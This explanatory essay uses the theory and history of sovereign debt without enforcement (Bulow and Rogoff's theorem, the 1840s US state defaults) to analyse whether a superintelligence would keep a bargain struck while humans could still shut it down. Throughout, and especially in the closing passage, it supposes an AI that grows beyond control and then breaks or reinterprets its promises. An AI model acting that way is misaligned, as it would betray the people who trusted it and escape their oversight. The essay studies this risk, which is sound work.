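# Sovereign debt without enforcement as an analogy for bargains between humans and a superintelligence

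## The bargain and the loan it resembles

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Some writers have asked whether people could make a deal with such a system while they still had power over it, and trust it to keep its side of the deal later. Sovereign debt, the money that states owe, raises a similar question because courts and creditors have little power over a state that decides not to pay. Economists have spent more than four decades asking why states pay anyway. Their answers bear on how far people could rely on a superintelligence's promise.

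Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the deal in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that could grow into a superintelligence but that humans can still shut down. It is indifferent to what humans want. The humans agree to let it grow, and in exchange it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against the deal because they expect the AI to have no reason to honour it once it has grown.

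The deal is still tempting. In one version, an AI laboratory negotiates with its own system while a reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would wipe out humanity and destroy the laboratory's system as well. The laboratory and its system would both do better with a deal that held than with no deal, but one of them has to act first.

### A debt that falls due after power has shifted

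In the bargain, humans are in the position of a lender. They deliver their whole side at the start, by giving up their chance to switch the system off and perhaps resources too, and then wait for the system to deliver its side. When someone buys bread, by contrast, the money and the bread change hands together, so neither side has to trust the other for long. Humans are also worse off than most lenders, because their borrower grows stronger while they wait.

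Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, borrows a simple model from the study of war between states that shows why the growth threatens a bargain. Two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, less a share *d* that the fighting destroys. If A wins with probability *p*, then A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). In one of Goldstein's examples, A has a 30% chance of winning and fighting destroys 20% of the pot, so B can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56% of it, and will not settle for less. Now suppose, to extend the example, that A's chance rises to 95% in a second period. B can then expect only 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Even if A promised B 60% of the pot in the first period, A can break the promise in the second and offer 5%, and B still gains nothing by fighting. B can foresee this and so has a reason to fight before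 A grows stronger, which is why Goldstein counts shifts in power among the main causes of preventive war.

Some bargains themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein's historical example is the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that would give a decisive advantage to whoever held it, so no agreement about its ownership could be stable. He sees the same difficulty in any agreement over an AI's right to improve itself or over its off-switch. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement still shifts some power to the AI. The bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is an extreme case, because humans lend the very means by which they could have enforced repayment.

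Goldstein confines his analysis to systems of roughly human-level power. A system far stronger than humans would lose so little by fighting them that a model of costly conflict would no longer apply, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on ant-hills. His argument therefore fits the time when humans decide whether to lend better than the time when the debt falls due, since the system may be far stronger by then.

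### What makes a debtor sovereign

If a homeowner stops paying the mortgage, the bank can go to court and have the house sold. A lender to a foreign state has no such easy remedy. *Differing Perceptions?*, by Weidemaier and Gulati, describes the traditional rule, under which nobody could sue a state in another state's courts or seize its assets to satisfy a judgment.

Both protections survive in weaker form. In American law, the U.S. Code's *Jurisdictional Immunities of Foreign States* (2011) makes foreign states immune from suit, with exceptions. The important ones for lenders apply when a state has waived its immunity or when the lawsuit concerns commercial activity. Whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose, so it doesn't help a state to argue that it spent the money on schools. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Immunity from attachment and execution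 of property of a foreign state* (2023), protects the state's property, again with exceptions. A lender who wants to remove both protections needs two waivers, as the blog Credit Slips points out in *You’ve sunk my battleship! And seized my carrier…* (2012).

A creditor today can often sue a state and win, but collecting is harder. *The Relevance of Law to Sovereign Debt* (Weidemaier and Gulati, 2015) explains that a court cannot order the seizure of assets in another country, so a state can protect its property by keeping it at home. Courts also tend to treat a state-owned company as a separate legal person, so the state can keep trading abroad through a company whose goods its creditors cannot seize. A creditor's victory therefore amounts to a partial embargo on the state's own commercial dealings abroad, which most economists think gives the state only a modest incentive to pay.

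Collateral, which is property that a borrower pledges and loses if it fails to pay, helps little for the same reason. A state can pledge a railway inside its own borders, but no foreign lender can come and take it. Weidemaier and Gulati mention one exception, Egypt in the 1870s, where the ruler, the Khedive, backed foreign loans with his own land and created special courts for his creditors. Weidemaier (2017), in *Courts, Sovereign Immunity, and Credible Commitment in Sovereign Debt Markets*, calls the view that immunity leaves creditors without effective remedies "substantially correct" but flawed. The view is a simplification, but it is close enough to the truth that most economic models of sovereign debt start from it.

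Without enforcement, there ought to be very little sovereign debt. *Sovereign Debt Puzzles* (Bolton, Gulati and Panizza, 2023) explains the standard model, which goes back to Eaton and Gersovitz (1981). A state that nobody can force to repay will do so only if default would hurt it more than repayment. Lenders know this and lend no more than the state would choose to repay. In the original model, a state that defaults loses its reputation and can never borrow again, so it has to live on whatever income each year brings, in good years and bad.

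Yet states borrow enormous sums, and most of the debt, by value, is not in default. The Bank of Canada (2025) estimates that US$425 billion of sovereign debt was in default in 2024, or 0.4% of global public debt. It counts a debt as in default when a state interrupts scheduled payments or seeks to renegotiate the terms. Advanced economies had no debt in default, and 13 governments accounted for 90% of the defaulted debt.

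These figures make states look somewhat more reliable than they are. They give the amount in default in a single year, not the share of loans that states eventually repay. A debt also drops out of the count once the state and its creditors agree new terms, even though the creditors have typically taken a loss. And in 2024, 86 governments were in default on at least some of their debt. The claim that states mostly pay is therefore much stronger when measured by dollars owed than by number of governments.

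Reputation does not easily explain even this much. According to Bolton and colleagues, numerical versions of the standard model imply that reputation alone would support debts close to zero. The punishment is too mild, because a state without access to credit loses only a way to even out its spending between good years and bad, and economists estimate that this is worth little. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, report figures from a model in which default also reduces a country's output directly. That model supports debt worth 53% of one quarter's output without any effect of reputation, and 59% with it. Governments in low- and middle-income countries borrow far more than such models predict.

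### Who plays which part

The bargain maps onto a sovereign loan as follows.

| Part | Sovereign debt | The bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | A state | The superintelligence |
| Lender | Foreign banks, bondholders and governments | Humanity |
| Loan | Money now | Freedom, resources or restraint now |
| Repayment | Principal and interest later | Protection or resources later |
| Default | Not paying what the state promised | Betrayal: not giving what the superintelligence promised |
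| Obstacle to enforcement | Legal immunity and few assets abroad | Power greater than humanity's |

The last row does not show that the state and the superintelligence are out of reach for different reasons. A state's immunity is a legal rule that foreign courts uphold, legislatures can narrow and the state can waive. A superintelligence would be out of reach because it was stronger, and a waiver of immunity would have no effect unless a court could enforce it.

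The bargain may therefore fit another account of sovereignty better. Gelpern and Panizza argue that the literature focuses too much on immunity and too little on authority, by which they mean a government's ability to make the rules for its own markets and to negotiate with other governments. Greece used this authority in March 2012. Weidemaier and Gulati recount that it changed its own law to impose new terms on investors who held bonds under Greek law, while it kept paying most of its foreign-law debt in full. A superintelligence that had outgrown human control could be able to change the terms of every promise it had made in the same way, with no foreign law to protect the other party.

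The timing differs too. A state is already sovereign when it signs for a loan, so lenders can charge doubtful borrowers more. They can also spread their money over many governments. In the bargain, humans could still compel the borrower on the day of signing, but they would lose that power by lending. They also could not spread the risk, because as Yudkowsky and Soares frame it, there is only one large loan.

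It is also less clear who owes the debt. Under a long-standing international rule, a new government inherits the old one's debts, although many people argue for an exception for "odious" debts run up by a despot. No comparable rule binds a superintelligence to what its younger self agreed to. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might regard the promise much as an adult regards one made at age four, though they warn against taking the analogy too far. For simplicity, we can assume that the superintelligence remains the same party throughout and ask whether it would then have reason to keep its promise.

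### Patience, reputation and sanctions

Whether a borrower has reason to repay depends partly on how much it cares about later benefits. Economists express this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of benefit received one period later. Someone who values £100 next year the same as £90 now has a yearly discount factor of 0.9, and a more patient person has a higher one.

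A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party prefers to keep at every point, with no outside enforcer. Two neighbours who take turns driving their children to school have such an agreement if each would rather do today's drive than lose the other's help for the rest of the year.

A borrower's *reputation for repayment* is what others believe about whether it will pay, based on its past conduct. Borrowers value this reputation because it helps them get credit. For example, a grocer lets a regular customer pay her bill at the end of the month because she has always done so, and she pays partly to keep the arrangement.

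A *direct sanction* is harm that a creditor can inflict on a defaulter beyond refusing to lend again. A garage uses one when it keeps a car until the owner pays for the repair. The usual examples against states are seizing assets and blocking trade.

These ideas fit together in one inequality. Suppose that a borrower can keep an amount *R* by defaulting today, that a good reputation would bring it a benefit *b* in every later period, and that default would destroy the reputation for good. With a discount factor δ, the future benefits are worth δ*b* + δ²*b* + δ³*b* and so on, which adds up to δ*b*/(1 − δ). If creditors can also inflict harm worth *S*, the borrower does at least as well by paying as long as

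*R* ≤ *S* + δ*b*/(1 − δ).

If the benefit *b* is 10 per period and there are no sanctions, a borrower with a discount factor of 0.9 will repay up to 90, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 will repay up to 990. Patience can therefore support very large debts, but only by multiplying *b*. If *b* is zero, even the most patient borrower has no reputational motive to repay.

### The argument from reputation

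One argument for trusting a superintelligence relies on the second term of that sum. It assumes that the superintelligence will want further dealings with humans, and that humans will deal only with a party that has kept its word. If those dealings are worth more to the superintelligence than whatever it could keep by betrayal, it will meet its obligations out of self-interest, even if it has no kindness or sense of honour. Thompson (2025) makes an argument of this kind in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, using the economics of trading on credit, among other ideas, to challenge the conventional view that a superintelligence with goals opposed to ours would destroy humanity.

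Sovereign debt is a good test of the argument because it has both a body of theory and a long record of borrowers whom nobody could easily compel. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1989 that reputation cannot support lending if a defaulter remains free to save abroad. If reputation struggles to bind a state that may well need credit again, anyone who expects it to bind a superintelligence needs to explain what the superintelligence would still need. They would also need to show that any conditions under which reputation does lead states to repay would hold for such a different kind of borrower.

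The test applies only to this one argument. A superintelligence might keep its word because it valued doing so, and the history of government bonds cannot show whether it would. The comparison also does not predict how any existing AI system will behave, because it concerns a borrower that humans can no longer compel.

It also leaves aside deals in which humans make the promises and so take the debtor's place. A separate literature considers what people might offer to early AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs, in return for cooperation. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, largely accepts earlier writers' view that a key bottleneck in such deals is humans' inability to make credible promises, though it treats the problem as more tractable than others do.

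## Why a borrower that can save gains by defaulting

In the standard model of sovereign debt, a state repays because it fears losing access to credit. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) explains when that fear is strong enough to make a state repay. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1988) argues in response that it is never strong enough if the state can put its money in a bank after defaulting.

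### The threat of losing credit

In one of Eaton and Gersovitz's examples, a country borrows when its crops fail and repays when the harvest is good. After a good harvest it could keep the money, but it would then face the next famine without a loan.

The country's choice comes down to a comparison. Suppose that it has income *y* this year and owes *P*. Let *u* be the satisfaction that it gets from a year's spending and δ its discount factor. Let *V*(credit) be the value of its future if it can still borrow, and *V*(no credit) the value of its future if it cannot. The country repays if

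*u*(*y* − *P*) + δ*V*(credit) ≥ *u*(*y*) + δ*V*(no credit).

On the left, the country pays and can still borrow. On the right, it keeps the money and can never borrow again.

For example, suppose a country earns 120 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, with an even chance of each. Foreign lenders agree to collect 20 from it in every good year and give it 20 in every bad year, so it can spend 100 every year. In a good year, it is tempted to keep the 20 and spend 120.

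Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so an extra unit matters less to a country that already spends a lot. On that assumption, keeping the money brings a gain of ln 120 − ln 100, or 0.18. Afterwards the country's spending would swing between 120 and 80 again, which lowers satisfaction by an average of 0.02 a year compared with a steady 100. With a discount factor of 0.91, these future losses add up to about 0.21 today, which exceeds the gain, so the country pays. With a discount factor of 0.85, they add up to only 0.12, and the country defaults.

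Eaton and Gersovitz's credit ceiling is the debt at which the two sides of the comparison are equal. If income rises and falls predictably, bigger swings raise the ceiling, because losing credit would hurt the country more. If income is uncertain, bigger swings can also lower it, because repayment may fall due during a run of bad years, when the country can least afford it.

The threat does not work on every borrower. A government that plans to borrow for a few years and never again will default as soon as it has to pay back more than it receives. Lenders can foresee this, so they won't lend to it at all. A fast-growing country is also a risky borrower, because it may not expect to need loans once it is rich. Lenders also cannot deter default by threatening to charge more interest next time, because a borrower that doesn't intend to pay has no reason to mind the rate.

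Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, reduce the reasoning to two periods. If default would cost the borrower 110 next year and the interest rate is 10%, lenders can safely lend 100. They will not lend 101, because the borrower would then prefer the penalty to repayment. In this model nobody defaults, so lenders never impose the penalty. A borrower that wants a larger loan would benefit from a harsher penalty. Without a penalty there would be no loans, and so no defaults. A record without defaults may therefore show only that lenders kept the loans small.

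Exclusion from credit also requires lenders to act together. A longer exclusion can support more debt, but Bulow and Rogoff point out that each lender would need to know how long the others will wait before they lend again. With many possible lenders, it is hard to see how they would all settle on the same length of time.

### Excusable default and repudiation

Grossman and Van Huyck (1985), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, start from three historical patterns: states tend to default in bad times, they usually still pay part of what they owe, and they can often borrow again soon afterwards. These patterns are hard to reconcile with a model in which one missed payment permanently ends a state's access to credit.

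Grossman and Van Huyck treat a sovereign loan as partly a form of insurance. An ordinary insurer collects premiums and pays out after a disaster. Writing and enforcing such contracts with many small insurers would be costly for a state, so it instead takes the payout in advance, as a loan, on the understanding that it will repay a lot after a good year and little or nothing after a terrible one.

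A shortfall that fits this understanding is an *excusable default*, while a refusal to pay that does not fit it is *repudiation*. If a country pays half of what it owes after an earthquake destroys its ports, lenders may accept that they took this risk when they made the loan. If the country pays half during an oil boom, it has repudiated its debt.

In Grossman and Van Huyck's model, lenders trust a state until it repudiates its debt, then expect no repayment from it. The state is most tempted to repudiate in the best years, because it owes most then. Eaton and Gersovitz expected the temptation to be greatest in bad years, since they assumed a repayment that is the same in good years and bad. Grossman and Van Huyck also consider a state that can regain lenders' trust after a while. This weakens the threat of losing that trust, just as it would if the state cared less about the future.

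The historical record only partly supports the insurance account. *Sovereign Debt* (Aguiar and Amador, 2013) reports work by Tomz and Wright on 169 default episodes. On average, output was 1.6 percentage points below trend when an episode began. But more than a third of the episodes began with output at or above trend, so a slump cannot have been the excuse for those.

A later theoretical result also raises doubts about how much default is planned insurance. In *Commitment in the Canonical Sovereign Default Model*, Mateos-Planas, McCrary and colleagues (2023) found that, in a standard version of the Eaton–Gersovitz model, a state never defaults if it can commit in advance to the circumstances in which it will default, even when default carries no penalty. Default in that model seems to come from the state's inability to commit.

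Bulow and Rogoff's argument does not depend on who is right about this. They allow the agreement between a state and its lenders to set a different payment for every possible circumstance, so a state that falls short in a way lenders would excuse is still keeping the agreement. They dispute the claim that reputation can prevent repudiation.

### Bulow and Rogoff's theorem

Eaton and Gersovitz mention that a country can also cope with bad years without borrowing, by holding reserves, investing in foreign assets or, if it fears drought, building irrigation dams. They thought that losing access to credit would probably still hurt, partly because creditors might confiscate a defaulter's assets abroad and leave it with reserves such as gold, which earns no interest.

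Confiscation, however, is a direct sanction. To isolate the effect of reputation, Bulow and Rogoff assume that creditors can do nothing to a defaulter except refuse to lend to it again. The defaulter can still buy a *cash-in-advance contract*, under which it pays first and receives money later, so nobody has to trust it. A bank deposit is a simple example, but the payout can also depend on events. A grain exporter might pay 10 today to receive 22 next year if the price of grain falls, and nothing otherwise.

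A foreign investor will sell such a contract as long as the average payout equals the deposit plus interest at the market rate and the country never has to pay anything more later. The grain contract meets both conditions if the interest rate is 10% and the price is as likely to fall as not, since the average payout is then 11.

The model concerns a country too small to affect the world interest rate, *r*. It faces many competing lenders who care only about their average return. Four quantities describe its position at any date:

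- *y* is its income this year.
- *W* is the market value of all the income it will ever produce, including this year's.
- *P* is the payment that it owes this year under its agreement with lenders. *P* is negative in years when the lenders pay the country.
- *D* is the market value of all the net payments that lenders expect from this year onwards. This is the country's debt.

Bulow and Rogoff's first theorem is that *D* can never be greater than zero, which means no lender will ever be owed anything because of a country's reputation alone. They prove this by assuming that some such debt exists and showing how the country could profit by defaulting on it.

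1. *Find the debt ceiling.* A country cannot pay out more than all the income it will ever have, so *D* is never more than *W*. There must therefore be some smallest fraction *k*, between 0 and 1, for which *D* never exceeds *kW* at any date or in any circumstance.

2. *Find a date when the debt is close to its ceiling.* If the debt always stayed well below *kW*, a smaller fraction than *k* would have been enough. So at some date *D* must be at least *k*(*W* − *y*), which is the same fraction of all the income still to come after this year.

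3. *Stop paying and make a deposit.* At that date, the country pays its lenders nothing and puts *k*(*W* − *y*) − (*D* − *P*) into a cash-in-advance contract. Because *D* is at least *k*(*W* − *y*), the deposit is no larger than *P*, the payment that the country would otherwise have made.

4. *Choose the payout.* Next year the investor pays the country *kW* − *D*, using next year's values of *W* and *D*. This is the gap between the ceiling and the debt that the country would have had. It cannot be negative, because *D* never exceeds *kW*. On average it equals the deposit plus interest, because next year's *W* is on average 1 + *r* times this year's *W* − *y*, and the same relation links next year's *D* to this year's *D* − *P*. The investor therefore has no reason to refuse.

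5. *Repeat every year.* The country uses each payout towards the next deposit. After both, it is out of pocket by *P* − *ky*, whereas the old agreement would have cost it *P*. So it has *ky* more to spend in every later year, whether times are good or bad.

6. *Draw the conclusion.* The country gains by defaulting unless *k* is zero. If *k* is zero, the debt can never be positive. Lenders can work this out too, so they never make the loan.

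Suppose the country that earns 120 or 80 faces an interest rate of 10%. Its future income averages 100 a year, which is worth 1,000 today, so *W* is 1,120 in a good year and 1,080 in a bad one. In a good year the country owes 20, and its later payments average zero, so *D* is 20. The ceiling *k* is therefore 20/1,120, or about 1.8%.

In a good year, the country refuses to hand over the 20 and instead deposits 17.86 under a contract that pays nothing if the next year is good and 39.29 if it is bad. The average payout is 19.64, which is 17.86 plus 10% interest. The country then makes the same deposit every year. It can spend 120 − 17.86 = 102.14 in a good year and 80 + 39.29 − 17.86 = 101.43 in a bad one. If it had kept its agreement, it would have spent 100 in both.

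| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending if the country keeps its agreement | 100 | 100 |
| Spending after default, without savings | 120 | 80 |
| Spending after default, with cash-in-advance contracts | 102.14 | 101.43 |

Economists call this *self-insurance*, meaning that the country covers its bad years from its own savings instead of from credit. Its spending stays almost perfectly steady, and it has money left over. It funds the first deposit with the money it refused to repay its lenders.

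A smaller agreement would fail in the same way. If lenders collected and paid out only 1 instead of 20, the country could default and make a deposit one-twentieth the size. Bulow and Rogoff need to assume nothing about the country's preferences except that it would rather have more than less, because defaulting leaves it with more to spend in every year.

### Why patience does not help

In the example with logarithms, a patient country repaid and an impatient one did not. But even a very patient borrower gains by defaulting if it can save. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe give a version of this result, originally Bulow and Rogoff's, that is easy to check in a 1997 article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review*.

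A government starts with only an investment project. Every second period, the project can take up to 1 unit of investment, and one period later it returns *A* units for each unit invested. The government can't store goods. Lenders have the same discount factor as the government, δ, and compete with each other, so the government must repay 1/δ one period later for each unit it borrows.

Let *A* be 1.5 and δ be 0.9. The government borrows 1, invests it and receives 1.5. It now owes 1/0.9, or 1.11.

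If the borrower repays, it has 0.389 left to consume. It can then borrow again next period, so it receives another 0.389 every second period forever. Discounting over two periods multiplies a benefit by 0.9² = 0.81, so the whole stream is worth 0.389/(1 − 0.81) = 2.05.

If the borrower defaults and cannot save, it consumes the full 1.5 at once. Without credit it can never invest in the project again, so default is worth 1.5 in total, which is less than repaying is worth.

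Suppose the government can save with what Cole and Kehoe call Swiss bankers, who accept deposits from anyone and always pay them back. The government defaults, deposits 0.9 and consumes 0.6. One period later the deposit has grown to 1, which is what the project needs. The project returns 1.5, and the government again deposits 0.9 and consumes 0.6. This stream of consumption is worth 0.6/0.19 = 3.16, so default is now much better than repayment.

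Repeating the calculation with other discount factors shows what patience can and cannot do.

| Discount factor | Repay for ever | Default, no savings | Default, with savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 0.90 | 2.05 | 1.50 | 3.16 |
| 0.99 | 24.62 | 1.50 | 25.63 |

A government that cannot save will repay if it is patient enough. Repaying is at least as good as defaulting if (*A* − 1/δ)/(1 − δ²) ≥ *A*, which simplifies to *A*δ³ ≥ 1. With *A* at 1.5, this holds when the discount factor is at least about 0.874. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 would have a project worth funding but could not get a loan of 1 for it, because lenders would expect it to default.

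When the government can save, no discount factor is high enough to make it repay. By defaulting, it consumes *A* − δ instead of *A* − 1/δ every second period. The total discounted gain is (1/δ − δ)/(1 − δ²) = 1/δ, which is exactly the debt that was due. The government therefore keeps the whole repayment and gives up nothing in return.

This happens because the government needs a lender only once. After the first project succeeds, it can fund every later project itself, so it gains nothing from a good relationship with its lenders. In the earlier inequality, *R* ≤ *S* + δ*b*/(1 − δ), saving reduces the benefit *b* to zero.

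Lending less at a time would not solve the problem, because the government could still use the lenders' money to become self-financing, only a little later. Suppose lenders provide only 0.5. The project returns 0.75, and the government owes 0.56. If it defaults and deposits all 0.75, it will have 0.83 to invest next period. That investment returns 1.25, from which the government can deposit 0.9 and fund the project in full from then on.

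Cole and Kehoe prove that no positive level of debt can last in this economy. After the debt reaches its highest present value, the government must on balance pay lenders more than it receives from them. If it defaulted at that point and saved what it would have paid, it could still make the same investments and consume just as much. It would also have savings it never needed to draw on, and it could spend some of them. Bulow and Rogoff instead look for the highest debt relative to future income, but the borrower's plan is the same.

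### When creditors can do harm

Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem brings back direct sanctions. Suppose that creditors can reduce the country's output in every year that it remains in default, for example by disrupting its trade. Let *S* now be the market value of all the output that the country would expect to lose. The theorem is that

*D* ≤ *S*.

If creditors could destroy 5 units of output every year for ever, and the interest rate were 10%, then *S* would be 5 for this year and 50 for later years, or 55 in total. Lenders could safely let the debt reach 55. Even a country with a long record of punctual payment could not borrow more than this.

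The proof treats any debt above *S* as supported only by reputation and applies the same deposit plan to that part. A country that defaulted on a debt of 60 would suffer sanctions worth 55, so it would gain 5. It could use the money it no longer paid to make up for the sanctions and replace whatever insurance its lenders had given it.

Even 55 may be too much, because countries can usually bargain with their creditors, and a creditor with a threat worth 55 may settle for less. Bulow and Rogoff develop this idea in a companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, where they write more cautiously about reputation. Apart from collateral, they name two explanations for repayment, reputation and sanctions, "each probably with some validity". The two theorems leave reputation for repayment no role in their model, though in their conclusion Bulow and Rogoff call it "at most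 a secondary factor" in real lending.

It can be hard to tell from outside why a country struggles to borrow after defaulting. The country appears to have lost its good reputation, but Bulow and Rogoff offer a different explanation: its existing creditors could seize its assets abroad, so it cannot simply default and then do business with foreign banks on a cash-in-advance basis.

They suggest testing this by looking at which courts lenders want to handle disputes. Lenders should insist on the courts of major creditor countries if legal rights matter, but should be equally happy with the debtor's own courts if only reputation does. Aguiar and Amador note that states typically issue international bonds in a major financial centre, such as New York or London, under that centre's law. This favours the legal explanation but isn't decisive, since lenders might choose New York or London for other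 reasons, such as experienced judges.

The two explanations also lead to different advice about debt relief. Bulow and Rogoff rejected the argument that forgiving poor countries' debts would harm those countries because they would lose their reputation for repayment. If that reputation never helped a country to borrow, the country loses nothing when its creditors forgive part of its debt.

### What the theorem assumes

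In the published version, *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) claim that the result holds for small countries "under fairly general conditions". The conditions are general in that the borrower can have almost any preferences, and lenders don't need to know them exactly. Bulow and Rogoff also say that the argument extends easily to lenders who dislike risk. But it relies on five assumptions about the borrower's environment.

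**The defaulter can save safely at the market rate.** The theorem depends mostly on this assumption, which requires the banks that hold the borrower's savings to keep their promises even though the borrower can break its own. Bulow and Rogoff justify it on the grounds that the legal systems of the investors' countries enforce the investors' commitments. Cole and Kehoe observe that most of the earlier literature assumed, openly or not, that a defaulter could not save at all. If savings are unsafe, credit may become valuable again.

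Savings must also be able to buy whatever credit can buy. Some economists had assumed that a country could buy foreign investment goods only with new loans, not with its own foreign currency reserves. A country would then have a reason to repay even if it had plenty of money. Bulow and Rogoff reject that assumption because a seller has no obvious reason to care whether a customer's dollars came from a bank loan or from exports. They argue that a lender who could stop the country from spending its own dollars would be interfering with the country's trade, which is a direct sanction.

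**Lenders compete.** If no lender offers the country anything the others don't, the country can replace a lender it cheats. But suppose one bank's long experience of the country saves the country 2 units compared with starting again elsewhere. Fear of losing that bank could then support a debt of up to 2. Bulow and Rogoff doubt that the cost of changing banks is large relative to most poor countries' foreign debts.

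**The country can insure against the same shocks as before.** In the example, the country needed a contract that paid out after a bad year. Without one, it could still save in an ordinary account, but a long run of bad years might empty it. Some models rule out such a contract by assuming that lenders can see when a country has had a bad year but nobody could prove it in court. A loan with an informal understanding could then offer insurance that no written contract could.

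Bulow and Rogoff give two replies. First, they find it hard to think of a shock that every potential lender could observe but no contract could mention. Second, much of what happens to a small country moves with events elsewhere, such as changes in commodity prices, so the country can protect itself by choosing suitable foreign assets. This protection would be imperfect, but they claim that if it comes close to perfect, reputation can support only a small debt. Cole and Kehoe cite work by Pesendorfer that gives reputation a larger role. If a government can hold only existing assets and cannot owe anything on any of them, it may have to bear some risk, and fear of that risk may be enough to make it repay.

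Bulow and Rogoff's theorem does not cover private information. Investors might be unable to see how much a country has invested at home, so a default could lead them to suspect that its economy was weaker than they had thought and to charge it more for insurance. Bulow and Rogoff conjecture that their reasoning would carry over to this case, but they admit that they did not resolve it.

**Future income has a finite value.** If a country earns 100 this year, its income grows by 2% a year and the interest rate is 5%, then *W* is 100 × 1.05/(0.05 − 0.02), or 3,500. If its income grew by 5% a year or more for ever, *W* would be infinite. The country could then keep paying off each loan with a larger one without its debt ever outgrowing its income, so there might never be a date at which it had to start paying back more than it borrowed. The plan to default at the peak starts from such a date.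 Cole and Kehoe mention that Mohr found a possible role for reputation in a model where a government can roll over its debts in roughly this way.

**A defaulter loses only its lenders' trust.** Bulow and Rogoff consider a country whose default would set off a trade war, and they accept that fear of this could support some debt. They treat the trade war like any other sanction, so the country can borrow as much as the war would cost it. Their theorem is therefore about a reputation for repaying loans, and it leaves open how much a borrower might lose if people who had never lent to it also stopped trusting it.

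## What states have done when they could not be forced to keep their word

Bulow and Rogoff's theorem implies that if creditors can do nothing to a defaulting state except refuse it new loans, nobody should lend to it, and a state that somehow got a loan should not repay it. Most debtor states are poor tests of this prediction. Their creditors could usually hurt them a little in other ways, so it is hard to tell whether they paid to avoid that harm or to protect their credit. A group of American states in the 1840s came much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

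### The American states that defaulted in the 1840s

During the 1830s, American states sold bonds to build canals and railways and to set up banks. Their combined debt rose from $81 million in 1835 to $198 million in 1841, according to *American State Government Bonds, 1830–43* (2005), and foreigners, most of them British, held about half of it. In 1841 and 1842, eight states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying.

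English (1996), in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default*, uses these defaults to test why states repay. The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution kept foreign creditors out of the federal courts. Military and trade sanctions were no use either, because each state belonged to a large country with an integrated economy. A British embargo on Pennsylvania, for example, would have achieved little if Pennsylvania could ship its goods through New York.

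Before Mississippi repudiated its debt, the Rothschilds drafted a protest and asked Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, to have it presented in Washington. He refused because British subjects who bought foreign securities did so "at their own risk", as quoted in *The American States’ Debt Crisis of the 1840s* (2012). The states' immunity from suit still held in 1933, when Monaco asked the US Supreme Court for permission to sue over repudiated Mississippi bonds it had come to own. The Court unanimously refused, as the reference article *Repudiation of State Debts* recounts.

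English finds that most states still repaid in full eventually. He infers that they did so to keep their access to capital markets, much as the reputational models predict.

The table shows what each defaulter did. It draws mainly on *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, 2004), whose debt figures are for 1841.

| Defaulter | Debt ($ million) | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 36.3 | Paid in full, with back interest |
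| Maryland | 15.2 | Paid in full, with back interest |
| Illinois | 13.5 | Settled with its creditors in the 1850s |
| Indiana | 12.8 | Settled, and resumed interest payments in 1848 |
| Michigan | 5.6 | Repaid the bonds it had received money for; repudiated $2.3 million that it said it had not |
| Louisiana | 24.0 | Accepted one bank's bonds; never paid interest on $21 million issued for three others |
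| Mississippi | 7.0 | Repudiated $5 million in February 1842 |
| Florida | 4.0 | Effectively repudiated its bank bonds in 1842 |
| Arkansas | 2.7 | Left its bank debt unpaid for decades, then repudiated most of its debts |

English's "most" seems to overstate how many states repaid. Wallis and colleagues count five of the nine as repudiating all or part of their debts. *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure*, a paper on the same crisis, counts four, and says three more substantially renegotiated theirs. On that count, only Pennsylvania and Maryland paid in full without substantial renegotiation. The record looks better in dollars, since the four southern states owed about $38 million and the other five about $83 million, though creditors of those five did not recover all of it.

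Some states raised much more property tax to try to pay their bondholders. Pennsylvania had raised almost none before the crisis, but property tax supplied 37% of its revenue from 1842 to 1848. Indiana increased its property tax revenue almost ninefold between 1835 and 1842. It still defaulted because the assessed value of its land fell from $8.23 an acre to $3.73, which suggests that it was unable to pay. By Bulow and Rogoff's reasoning, both states should have kept the money.

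According to *Repudiation in Antebellum Mississippi*, English also found that states with less debt per head tended to resume payment and make up the missed interest, while those with more tended to settle for less than they owed or repudiate. A borrower that pays only to protect its credit would behave this way.

Mississippi is the exception. Its debt was fairly light, and its property tax alone would have covered the interest on the bonds it had issued to set up the Union Bank. In 1841 its legislature passed a resolution against repudiation, but the following February the state repudiated the bonds. It argued that the legislature had passed the amended law only once instead of twice, and that the bank had sold the bonds on terms the law did not allow. Wallis and colleagues call these reasons technicalities and think the state more likely repudiated because it felt, with some justification,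 that the bank had robbed it.

They see the same pattern in other states. Those that repudiated their debts always felt they had been victims of corruption, while those that defaulted without repudiating usually blamed their own incompetence. In the South, the banks had mainly served wealthy planters, and voters had never expected to pay for them. Arkansas's Real Estate Bank, for example, had only 284 stockholders. These grievances were often real, but each state also judged its own case. A superintelligence could judge its own case too, and it would probably be better than the Mississippi legislature at finding a flaw in an old agreement.

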